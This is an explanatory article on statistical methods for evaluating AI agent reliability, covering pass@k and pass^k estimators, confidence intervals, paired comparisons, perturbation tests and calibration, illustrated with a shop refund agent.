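A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same text.

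Repeated runs often differ in practice, even when the model always picks the most probable token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can affect the last digits. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many users' requests together, and the order of its additions can depend on how busy it is and which chip it uses. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks. Slow tools, the simulated customer's wording and the test machine's memory limit add more variation.

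Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the combined effect. They tested three open models in two scaffolds, each at the model's recommended temperature and at temperature 0. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task runs. A configuration's ten scores differed only by chance, but the highest and lowest were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. The standard deviation of a configuration's scores was typically 1.5 points. With that much variation, two equally good agents, each scored on one pass through the benchmark, will differ by 3 points or more about 16% of the time.

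Temperature 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation for any pairing of model and scaffold, and it lowered some scores. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold. A team that sets the temperature to 0 only for its tests may therefore be testing an agent that behaves differently from the one its customers use.

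Pairs of runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the trace. For DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold, the median first difference came at token 5, and temperature 0 only delayed it to token 56. In one example at temperature 0, a model had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework, and the first 93 tokens of two runs were identical. One run then continued with "Let me search", searched a single file, and inserted the method where it broke the syntax. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and found the right place. The choice of verb may have caused the failure, since each token depends on all the tokens before it, but one pair of runs can't prove that.

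Two runs can also differ in wording but end the same way. *ContractBench* (2026) used temperature 0, fixed random seeds and a simulated clock, and ran each model three times on 33 tasks. Results hardly varied on 25 of them. The other eight accounted for most of the variation, typically because the agent had to act before something expired or stay within a request limit.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

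If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its runs are independent, then for that task

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

The score for a set of tasks is the average of the individual task scores. pass@k is useful when something can pick out the good attempt, as when a coding agent writes five fixes and keeps one that passes the project's tests. It is misleading for refunds, because a failed attempt may already have sent money to the wrong card. pass^k is closer to what the shop needs, since it gives the chance that k customers with the same request all get the right result. Scores with different values of k aren't comparable, because pass@k rises with k and pass^k falls.

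The true p is unknown, so the team has to estimate these scores from m runs with c successes. Write C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of m, with C(a, k) = 0 if a is smaller than k. The standard estimators are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k).

Suppose the lamp task succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, and the shop wants k = 3. There are 120 ways to choose three runs. All three succeed in 35 of them, and all three fail in one. So pass@1 is 70%, pass@3 is 1 − 1/120 = 99.2%, and pass^3 is 35/120 = 29.2%.

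The formula with combinations is an unbiased estimator of pass^3, meaning that its average over many tests equals the true value. The plug-in estimate, which cubes the observed success rate (0.7³ = 34.3%), is too high on average because cubing magnifies lucky results more than unlucky ones. If the true success probability is 0.7, the true pass^3 is 34.3%, but the plug-in estimate averages 38.6% over many tests of ten runs each.

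Another mistake is to calculate pass^k by averaging the success rates of all tasks and then raising that average to the power k. Suppose half the tasks have a success probability of 0.9 and half 0.5. The average is 0.7, and 0.7⁵ is 17%. The true pass^5 is the average of 0.9⁵ (59%) and 0.5⁵ (3%), which is 31%. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026), agents played 119 winning endgames in Chinese chess against a strong engine, three times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 22.1% of its games. If its chance of winning had been the same in every position, its pass@3 would have been 52.7% and its pass^3 1.1%. The actual figures were 38.7% and 5.9%, because its wins clustered in certain positions.

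*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a cruder error, in which the software counts the unit tests of a single run as if they were separate runs. An agent whose only attempt passes 4 of 10 unit tests has failed the task, but the formula gives it a pass@5 of 97.6%, or 100% if the attempt passes 2 of 5 tests.

All these formulas assume that the runs are independent. If a provider reuses stored answers, repeated runs look more consistent than they are. Shared conditions have a similar effect. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that if the success probability shifts with a hidden condition, such as the state of a cache, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power k. Suppose the payment service fails one day in ten and the agent is otherwise perfect. The chance that five runs on the same random day all succeed is 90%, while independent runs would give 0.9⁵ = 59%.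 The team should therefore spread its runs over several days.

### Average success and consistency

Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of the 507 business tasks in their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench. These are the six with the highest average success, not counting models that the researchers trained on such tasks themselves:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
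|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 13.4% |

Kimi-K3 passed 93.89% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its published pass^20 is only 17.60%. Even that figure is inflated, because Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimate. They explain that the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so it barely distinguishes agents on hard tasks. With 20 runs and k = 20, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks passed in every run. A task with 19 successes adds nothing to it, but adds 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a full pass, to the plug-in estimate. Claude Opus 5's two figures are identical, which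 suggests that its published figure is the unbiased estimate. The last column is therefore the fairer comparison.

GPT-6 Astra is fifth by average success and second by consistency. Its average is within a point of Kimi-K3's, so a customer who asks once has about the same chance of success with either. But GPT-6 Astra passed every run or failed every run on 378 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks. The shop could learn which requests GPT-6 Astra always gets wrong and send those to its staff, whereas almost any request might go wrong with Kimi-K3. If the shop could check each result and safely try again, Kimi-K3 would be the better choice.

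The all-20 figures depend partly on the simulated customer, whose wording varied between runs, and on system errors such as a failed connection to the model, which Li and colleagues counted as failures. If 1% of runs failed because of such errors, even a flawless agent would have a pass^20 of about 82%. The figures come from repeats of the same requests, so they don't measure how the agents cope with deliberate changes in wording or tools.

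### How uncertain a score is

An agent may score well by chance, either because it was lucky in its runs or because the task set happens to contain unusually easy tasks. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive a formula that separates these two sources of chance.

Take M tasks with N runs each. A run on a task with success probability p counts as 1 or 0, and its variance is p(1 − p). The share of successes over N independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/N. The score is the average of M such shares, so luck in the runs contributes

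(average of p(1 − p) / N) / M

to its variance. Now suppose the tasks are a random sample of the requests the agent might receive, and that p has variance V across those requests. The average of p over M random tasks then has variance V/M. Adding the two parts gives

variance of the score = (V + average of p(1 − p) / N) / M.

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true success rate.

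For example, suppose we draw 100 tasks from a population in which half the requests have success probability p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.5. The true success rate is 70%. Each p is 0.2 away from that average, so V = 0.04. The average of p(1 − p) is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17.

| Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error for future requests | Standard error for these 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.6 points | 4.1 points |
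| 5 | 500 | 2.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2.2 points | 0.9 points |
| No limit | No limit | 2.0 points | 0 |

The shop cannot reduce the standard error for future requests below 2.0 points by repeating these 100 tasks, because the tasks are only a sample of what customers may ask.

In practice V and p are unknown, but the shop can estimate the standard error without them by calculating each task's share of successes, then dividing the standard deviation of those M shares by √M. The shares differ between tasks for both reasons, so the estimate covers both parts of the formula. With five runs per task, the standard deviation is about 27 points and the standard error 2.7. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 65% to 75%. Another method is the bootstrap, which draws a new set of M tasks from the existing ones thousands of times, allowing repeats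 and keeping all the runs of each task together. The middle 95% of the resulting scores forms the interval.

Counting every run as a separate task makes the standard error too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, where each task had a success probability between 0 and 1. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as independent tasks gave 2.5 points.

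These intervals also work poorly for a single task that always passes. Twenty successes in 20 runs give an estimated standard error of zero, although the true failure rate could be as high as 14% by the calculation used earlier for clean runs. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues argue that pass@k gives unstable rankings when there are few runs. They recommend a Bayesian estimate of the success probability, which starts from a prior assumption and so keeps some uncertainty even when every run succeeds.

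### These tasks or future requests

Which of the table's last two columns to use depends on the question. If the shop wants to know whether today's version of the agent passes the 100 tasks more often than yesterday's, the only uncertainty is random variation between runs, which enough repeats will average out. If it wants to tell its managers that the agent handles 70% of refund requests, it also has to allow for the requests it didn't test.

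Treating the tasks as a sample can make the interval much wider. Li and colleagues do this, and their 95% interval for Claude Opus 5 is 62.8% to 70.2%, even after 10,140 runs. Their figures imply a margin of only about 0.4 points either way for the score on the 507 tasks themselves. The wider interval still describes only requests that resemble the ones in the benchmark, and Li and colleagues don't claim that their tasks are a random sample of office work.

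For a claim about future requests, adding new tasks reduces uncertainty more than repeating the same ones. In the example, one run of each of 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.7 for five runs of each of 100 tasks. For tests of code generation, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends starting with two or three runs per task to see how much of the variation comes from the runs, then using the remaining runs for more problems.

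However, an extra run takes only computing time, while a new refund task needs an expected database, a reference solution and someone to check them. The shop also needs repeated runs to estimate pass^5 and find out which tasks are unreliable. A small team might run each task five times while it gradually writes new ones.

### Comparing two agents

The confidence intervals of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 on Thinkingbox-Bench overlap widely, but that alone doesn't establish that the agents are equally good. Both attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. A paired comparison removes this shared effect. For each of the M tasks, the tester subtracts one agent's share of successes from the other's, then averages the differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √M.

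Suppose a new version of the refund agent is 3 percentage points more likely to succeed on every task in the 100-task example. With 20 runs per task, treating the two versions as if they had attempted unrelated tasks gives a standard error of 3.1 points for the difference. Pairing the results by task reduces it to 1.3 points. Pairing helps less if the new version is much better at some tasks and worse at others. Alternating the two versions' runs also makes sense, so that an outage affects both.

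Milletarì and Kundu used pairing to compare two versions of Qwen3.8-27B on Thinkingbox-Bench, before and after further training. On the 104 banking support tasks, average success rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, a gain of 14.5 points with a stated standard error of 1.2. Random variation between runs would alone produce a standard error of about that size, so the stated figure applies only to those 104 tasks. For similar new tasks, the standard error is probably between 1.2 points and the 4.5 points an unpaired comparison would give, and the gain is clear either way. The observed success rate fell on 28 of the tasks, though some of those drops will be due to chance.

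To compare consistency, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks where the two agents differ. Say there are 14 tasks that the new refund agent passes in every run and the old one doesn't, and 4 where the reverse is true. If the two were equally consistent, each of these 18 tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time.

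Related tasks need more care because their results tend to be correlated. If the shop writes ten variants for each of ten orders, an agent that misunderstands gift cards may fail all ten variants of a gift-card order. With a correlation of 0.5 between results for variants of the same order, the 100 tasks give about as much information as 18 unrelated ones. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has 97 tasks built from 15 industrial cases and calculates its intervals by case. The shop can do the same by resampling whole orders in the bootstrap.

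Comparing many agents or prompts makes a false alarm more likely, because each test at the 5% level has its own 5% chance of one. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested whether coding agents do better when told how many tokens they have left. Every condition used the same 136 tasks with four runs each, and one control group received a meaningless status message instead. The researchers chose a single main comparison in advance and also reported four secondary tests. Only two of those four would have passed the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

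Leaderboards often rank agents whose scores are too close to show which is better. *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the rankings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which requires at least five runs of each task. In 24 of 25 pairs of neighbouring agents, chance could explain the difference in scores. Neighbours have the closest scores, so this doesn't make the whole ranking meaningless, but the agents ranked 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%.

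### How many runs a 3-point gain needs

A power calculation tells the shop how many runs it needs before it starts. Bjarnason and colleagues use the usual convention of a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. If σ is the standard deviation of the score between rounds, each version needs

rounds = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / gain)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. On SWE-bench Verified, where σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 3-point gain requires four rounds, since 2 × 7.85 × 0.25 = 3.9. The score on the shop's 100 tasks is much noisier, with a σ of 4.1 points.

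| Gain | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | The shop's 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 rounds, 18,000 runs per version | 267 rounds, 26,700 runs per version |
| 3 points | 4 rounds, 2,000 runs per version | 30 rounds, 3,000 runs per version |
| 10 points | 1 round, 500 runs per version | 3 rounds, 300 runs per version |

The formula requires a known σ, which can't be estimated from a single round, so the shop needs earlier results or a small pilot. The numbers also apply only to the tasks in the test.

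To establish a 3-point gain on future requests, the shop has to account for the change helping some requests more than others. Suppose the true gain has a standard deviation of 10 points between tasks. With one run per task, the shop needs about 3,050 tasks. With five runs per task, it needs about 680 tasks, or 3,400 runs per version. With only 100 tasks, it would need more than 200 runs of each, so five runs of each can't reliably detect a 3-point gain. Whether a gain of that size justifies releasing the change is a separate decision.

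### When repeats cost too much

Repeating runs is expensive. Halving the part of the error that comes from the runs takes four times as many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment used 25.6 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run. They acknowledge that this is a concern for groups with little computing power, but argue that a wrong decision based on a noisy score may cost more in the end. That is a good argument when a company is choosing a model for a year, but a weak one when a developer is trying five prompts in an afternoon.

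That developer can often use far fewer runs, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Detecting a 10-point gain on the shop's 100 tasks takes three rounds, or 300 runs per version, instead of 3,000 runs. If three rounds don't show a clear improvement, the effect is probably smaller, and the developer can decide whether it is worth measuring.

Testing can also stop once the answer is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps repeating tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops repeating the others. In an evaluation planned with ten runs of each of 200 tasks, the method removed 57% to 97% of the runs across nine settings and led to equivalent overall conclusions. It samples more cautiously when scores are near zero, because a rare success may be important there.

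A developer can't safely save runs by checking an ordinary significance test after every batch and stopping at the first positive result. With ten evenly spaced checks, a test with a nominal 5% false alarm rate produces a false alarm about 19% of the time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops. A simpler remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this for a plan of 880 coding tasks with five runs each. It randomly selects which of the 4,400 runs to carry out before seeing any results, and its interval accounts for the skipped runs and tasks.

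A tester can also give some tasks more runs than others. The variance of a single run, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5, so *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) gives more repeats to tasks that an agent passes about half the time. In the 100-task example, the best possible split would reduce the variance from the runs by only about 6%, but the reduction would be much larger for an agent like GPT-6 Astra, whose result never changed on three quarters of the tasks. The tester still has to average within each task before averaging across tasks, or tasks with more runs will count more toward the score.

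A team can also run fewer tasks or end runs early. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites research in which keeping only tasks of medium difficulty reduced the cost and largely preserved the leaderboard. Its own method stops a run early and predicts the result from the partial trace, using records of other agents on the same task. Both methods suit ranking many agents better than they suit the shop, which needs to know how many refund requests its agent handles correctly. A score on tasks of medium difficulty doesn't estimate that number, because it leaves out the easy requests that customers make most often.

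## Testing under changed wording, tools and faults

An agent that passes the lamp refund task in all 20 runs may still fail when a customer words the request differently, a developer renames a database field or the refund tool times out. A perturbation test makes such a change on purpose and checks whether the agent still gets the right result. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) found that the success rate of agents built on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, fell from 96.9% to 88.1% after modest changes to their tasks.

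### Variants of the lamp task

The shop can change the customer's first message, the tools or the payment service while leaving order 4471 and the refund policy alone:

| Change | Example | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "lamp went back last wk, wheres my refund??" | One refund of $72 |
| Field name | `orderId` instead of `order_id` | One refund of $72 |
| Tool name | `send_refund` instead of `issue_refund` | One refund of $72 |
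| Date format | "2 October 2026" instead of "2026-10-02" | One refund of $72 |
| Timeout before payment | The first refund call fails and the second works | One refund of $72 |
| Timeout after payment | The refund tool pays $72, then reports a timeout | One refund of $72 |
| Lasting outage | The payment service is down for the whole run | No refund, and a message that says so |

The database stays the same, so the original grader works for every row except the last. For renamed fields, the harness needs a software layer that translates between the agent and the tools. In Rabanser and colleagues' τ-bench tests, the agent sees `reservationId`, and the layer changes it back to `reservation_id` before the call reaches the database. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) makes the test stricter by returning an error when the agent uses a tool's old name, so an agent can't pass by relying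 on memorised names.

The timeout after payment is the most dangerous variant, because an agent that retries sends the customer $144. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a remedy in a simulated environment. Before retrying, the software checks whether the action has already happened. It also attaches an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The remedy significantly reduced duplicate actions, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

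When the shop compares two versions of its agent, both should face the same faults at the same points. Otherwise one version could score higher just because the payment service failed less often during its runs. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the same tasks, fault schedule and success criteria for every method it compares.

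### Checking that the right answer is still right

A small change in wording can change the correct outcome. "I sent the lamp back last week" and "I'm sending the lamp back this week" look similar, but the second customer shouldn't get a refund yet. A change in format can do the same. If the order record gives the delivery date as 02/10/2026, an agent could reasonably read it the American way, as 10 February, and refuse the refund as too late, which would be a fault in the test variant rather than the agent.

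A variant can also make the task easier. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task and automatically discarded only formatting debris and texts shorter than ten characters. In one of their GAIA examples, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. Including the order number in the lamp request would make that task easier in the same way.

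The shop can run its reference solution through the changed tools to confirm that the task is still solvable. The solution is a script that doesn't read the customer's message, so a person should compare each rewording with the original, fact by fact. A language model can do a first check. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) use one in *AgentPerturb* to confirm that each variant changes only one source of information, keeps the goal and leaves at least one way to succeed. They reject and regenerate any variant that fails.

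The simulated customer also needs instructions to keep up the new style, or it may open with typos and then stop making them. The shop has to repeat the original task along with the variants, so that it doesn't mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the change.

### Measuring four kinds of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues have made the broadest attempt to measure agent reliability. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries define reliability, and arrived at four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

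*Consistency* is about repeated runs of the same task. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Unlike pass^k, the measure scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. With only five runs, it also overstates the consistency of erratic agents, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 rather than 0. The consistency score combines this measure with two others, one for whether the agent takes similar steps in each run and one for whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.

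*Robustness* compares accuracy before and after a change:

robustness = accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, with a maximum of 1.

A drop in accuracy from 80% to 72% gives a ratio of 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues calculate this ratio separately for faults, changes to the environment and rewording, then average the three. Because each ratio uses overall accuracy, an agent that fails ten tasks it previously passed and passes ten it previously failed still scores 1, so the shop should also look at the individual tasks.

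*Predictability* depends on the agent's stated confidence in its own success. If c is that confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)².

The averaged term is the Brier score. For an agent that states 90% confidence, it is 0.01 if the agent succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

*Safety* here means only limited harm from mistakes:

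safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations).

A GPT-4o judge checks for violations such as wrong refund amounts and skipped identity checks. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium-severity one as 0.5 and a high-severity one as 1.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters, and they recommend treating it as a hard limit instead. If the refund agent made a mistake of the highest severity on 1% of tasks, its safety score would still be 0.99, and a four-way average would fall by only 0.0025. The safety score has a milder form of the same problem, because minor violations on 4% of tasks would also give 0.99.

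### What the tests found

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each attempted GAIA's 165 tasks, which involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors. The researchers ran every task five times, wrote five paraphrases of each, changed data formats and parameter names, and injected faults into 20% of tool calls. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

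Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months. τ-bench showed moderate gains in reliability and GAIA almost none. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The τ-bench scores in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* are an example of the more favourable case:

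| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats and names | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Predictability | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for coping with faults, but scores for coping with rewording range from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that wording matters more on GAIA than in airline tasks because a slightly different reading can lead a GAIA agent to run a different web search, while an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from.

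However, the fault test was gentler than its 20% fault rate implies. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool makes up to three recovery attempts, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault therefore reaches the agent in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls, and a run with ten calls has about a 19% chance of at least one fault reaching the agent. The tool also never does its work before reporting a fault, so the test leaves out the case where a payment goes through but the call then times out. High scores on this test are weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with a failing payment service.

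Changing the information an agent receives lowers scores more than rewording does, even for newer models. Xu and colleagues removed information from the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions, or added irrelevant information or errors to them. When a fact is missing, the agent sometimes has to ask for it before it can succeed. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, lost an average of 21.8% of their original score on a benchmark of professional work and 26.4% on one of software tools. Each benchmark had only 25 tasks, so the figures for individual models are rough.

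For Hunyuan-3-High, which was studied more closely, rewriting a tool's description lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. A false description causes no error message. If the refund tool's description asked for dollars but the tool expected cents, the agent would enter 72 for a $72 refund, the customer would get 72 cents, and the tool would report success.

### An agent's confidence in its own success

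To send the refund agent's likely mistakes to its staff, the shop needs the agent's confidence to be higher in successes than in failures. This property is called *discrimination*. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random success has higher stated confidence than a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. *Calibration* is a separate property, meaning that stated confidence matches the success rate. For example, about 80% of the runs with 80% stated confidence should succeed. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use that confidence to decide which refunds to check.

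Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

Part of the improvement in predictability comes from higher accuracy. An agent with accuracy *a* that always states *a* as its confidence scores 1 − *a*(1 − *a*). This baseline is 0.76 at GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.84 at GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.2 scored 0.70, below its baseline, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same as its baseline.

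Coding agents can be far too confident that a fix is correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, then asked a second agent built on the same model to review each fix and estimate its chance of being correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but the true success rate was 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates were also barely better than guessing at distinguishing correct fixes from incorrect ones, with discrimination scores between 0.51 and 0.58.

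Asking the reviewer to look for bugs first helped somewhat. In one task, a reviewer with the standard prompt gave a plausible one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new prompt lowered confidence in good and bad fixes about equally, so the estimates were less inflated but no better at identifying failures. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using stated confidence to rank runs, and treating it as a probability only after correcting it against actual results.

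A model's internal activity may be a better guide to whether an agent succeeds. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared methods that use this activity with methods that use only the model's output probabilities, and an internal method performed best in all nine combinations of model and environment. Users of commercial models usually can't see that activity, which is why Rabanser and colleagues relied on asking the agent.

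### How far the conclusions hold

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover little of what agents do, because they used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. With only 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. On GAIA, agents could find some of the answers in a file in their own environment or in copies online, but the researchers blocked access to both for the final version.

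They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy. Six of the 15 are reasoning models that don't let users change the temperature, so these ran at their defaults. If those add variation, the comparison with older models could understate how much consistency has improved.

The equal weights are a matter of judgement too. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper*, a commentary on an earlier version of the study, that they chose their metrics before running the experiments so that the results couldn't influence the choice. But the weights still affect the ranking. On the tracker, the first agent leads the third by 0.02 overall, and that lead disappears if consistency counts only outcomes, not whether the agent took similar steps at similar cost. For refunds, the shop may not care whether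 the agent reads the policy before or after looking up the order. The finding that reliability lags accuracy also partly reflects the scale, because robustness to faults and to changed formats makes up two ninths of the overall score and was already close to its maximum.

Greater capability doesn't guarantee reliability, although near-perfect accuracy does guarantee high consistency. An agent with 99% average accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least (2 × 0.99 − 1)², or 0.96. At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether failures are confined to gift-card orders or could happen to any customer. Even a perfect score on the original wording doesn't show how well an agent handles other wordings.

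Results from Xu and colleagues give the objection some support. Their three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, but the overall link between capability and robustness was weak and could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on a general capability index, yet Pro lost 4.4% of its score on the professional tasks and Flash lost 46.6%. The shop therefore has to test its own agent under the conditions it expects. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that any claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence is valid only until the model or its tools change.

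Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that when an agent works alone in a high-stakes setting, the pattern of its failures matters until its accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. They acknowledge that a linear extrapolation of their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

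## Measuring performance at each step

An agent that completes 80% of a shop's lamp refunds may fail the rest because it skips the identity check or because it misreads the policy, and the overall score doesn't distinguish between the two. Scoring each step separately can show which problem the agent has. It also helps explain why agents that rarely make a mistake at any one step still fail many long tasks.

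### How errors add up

If a run has n steps, all of them must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then the run succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, an agent completes 61% of 50-step runs. At 95% per step, it completes only 36% of 20-step runs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which the success rate drops to s:

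n = ln(s) / ln(p).

Agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, the success rate becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))^n.

With a 5% error rate and 80% of errors repaired, only 1% of steps go wrong for good, and the agent completes 82% of 20-step runs instead of 36%. In this table, repairing 80% of errors moves an agent down one row:

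| Success per step | 6 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | Success falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 36% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 94% | 82% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.8% | 99% | 96% | 90% | 347 steps |

Agents often fix their own errors. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examines successful runs on 36 command-line tasks by four versions of an agent. In 39% to 44% of those runs, depending on the version, the agent ran into an error, then diagnosed and fixed it.

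An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, a message or tool result contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. This suggests that many failed runs already contained the information needed for a repair. The figures don't give a repair rate, because the sample leaves out every run that an agent rescued. Some errors, such as a refund to the wrong card, can't be repaired once they happen.

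### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that a step is equally reliable wherever it occurs. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model tested without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, had no mistakes in fewer than half of its runs. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, the share of runs without a mistake would have taken 69 turns to fall below half.

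The researchers then edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than on the first turn, so the length of the history also lowered accuracy. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes.

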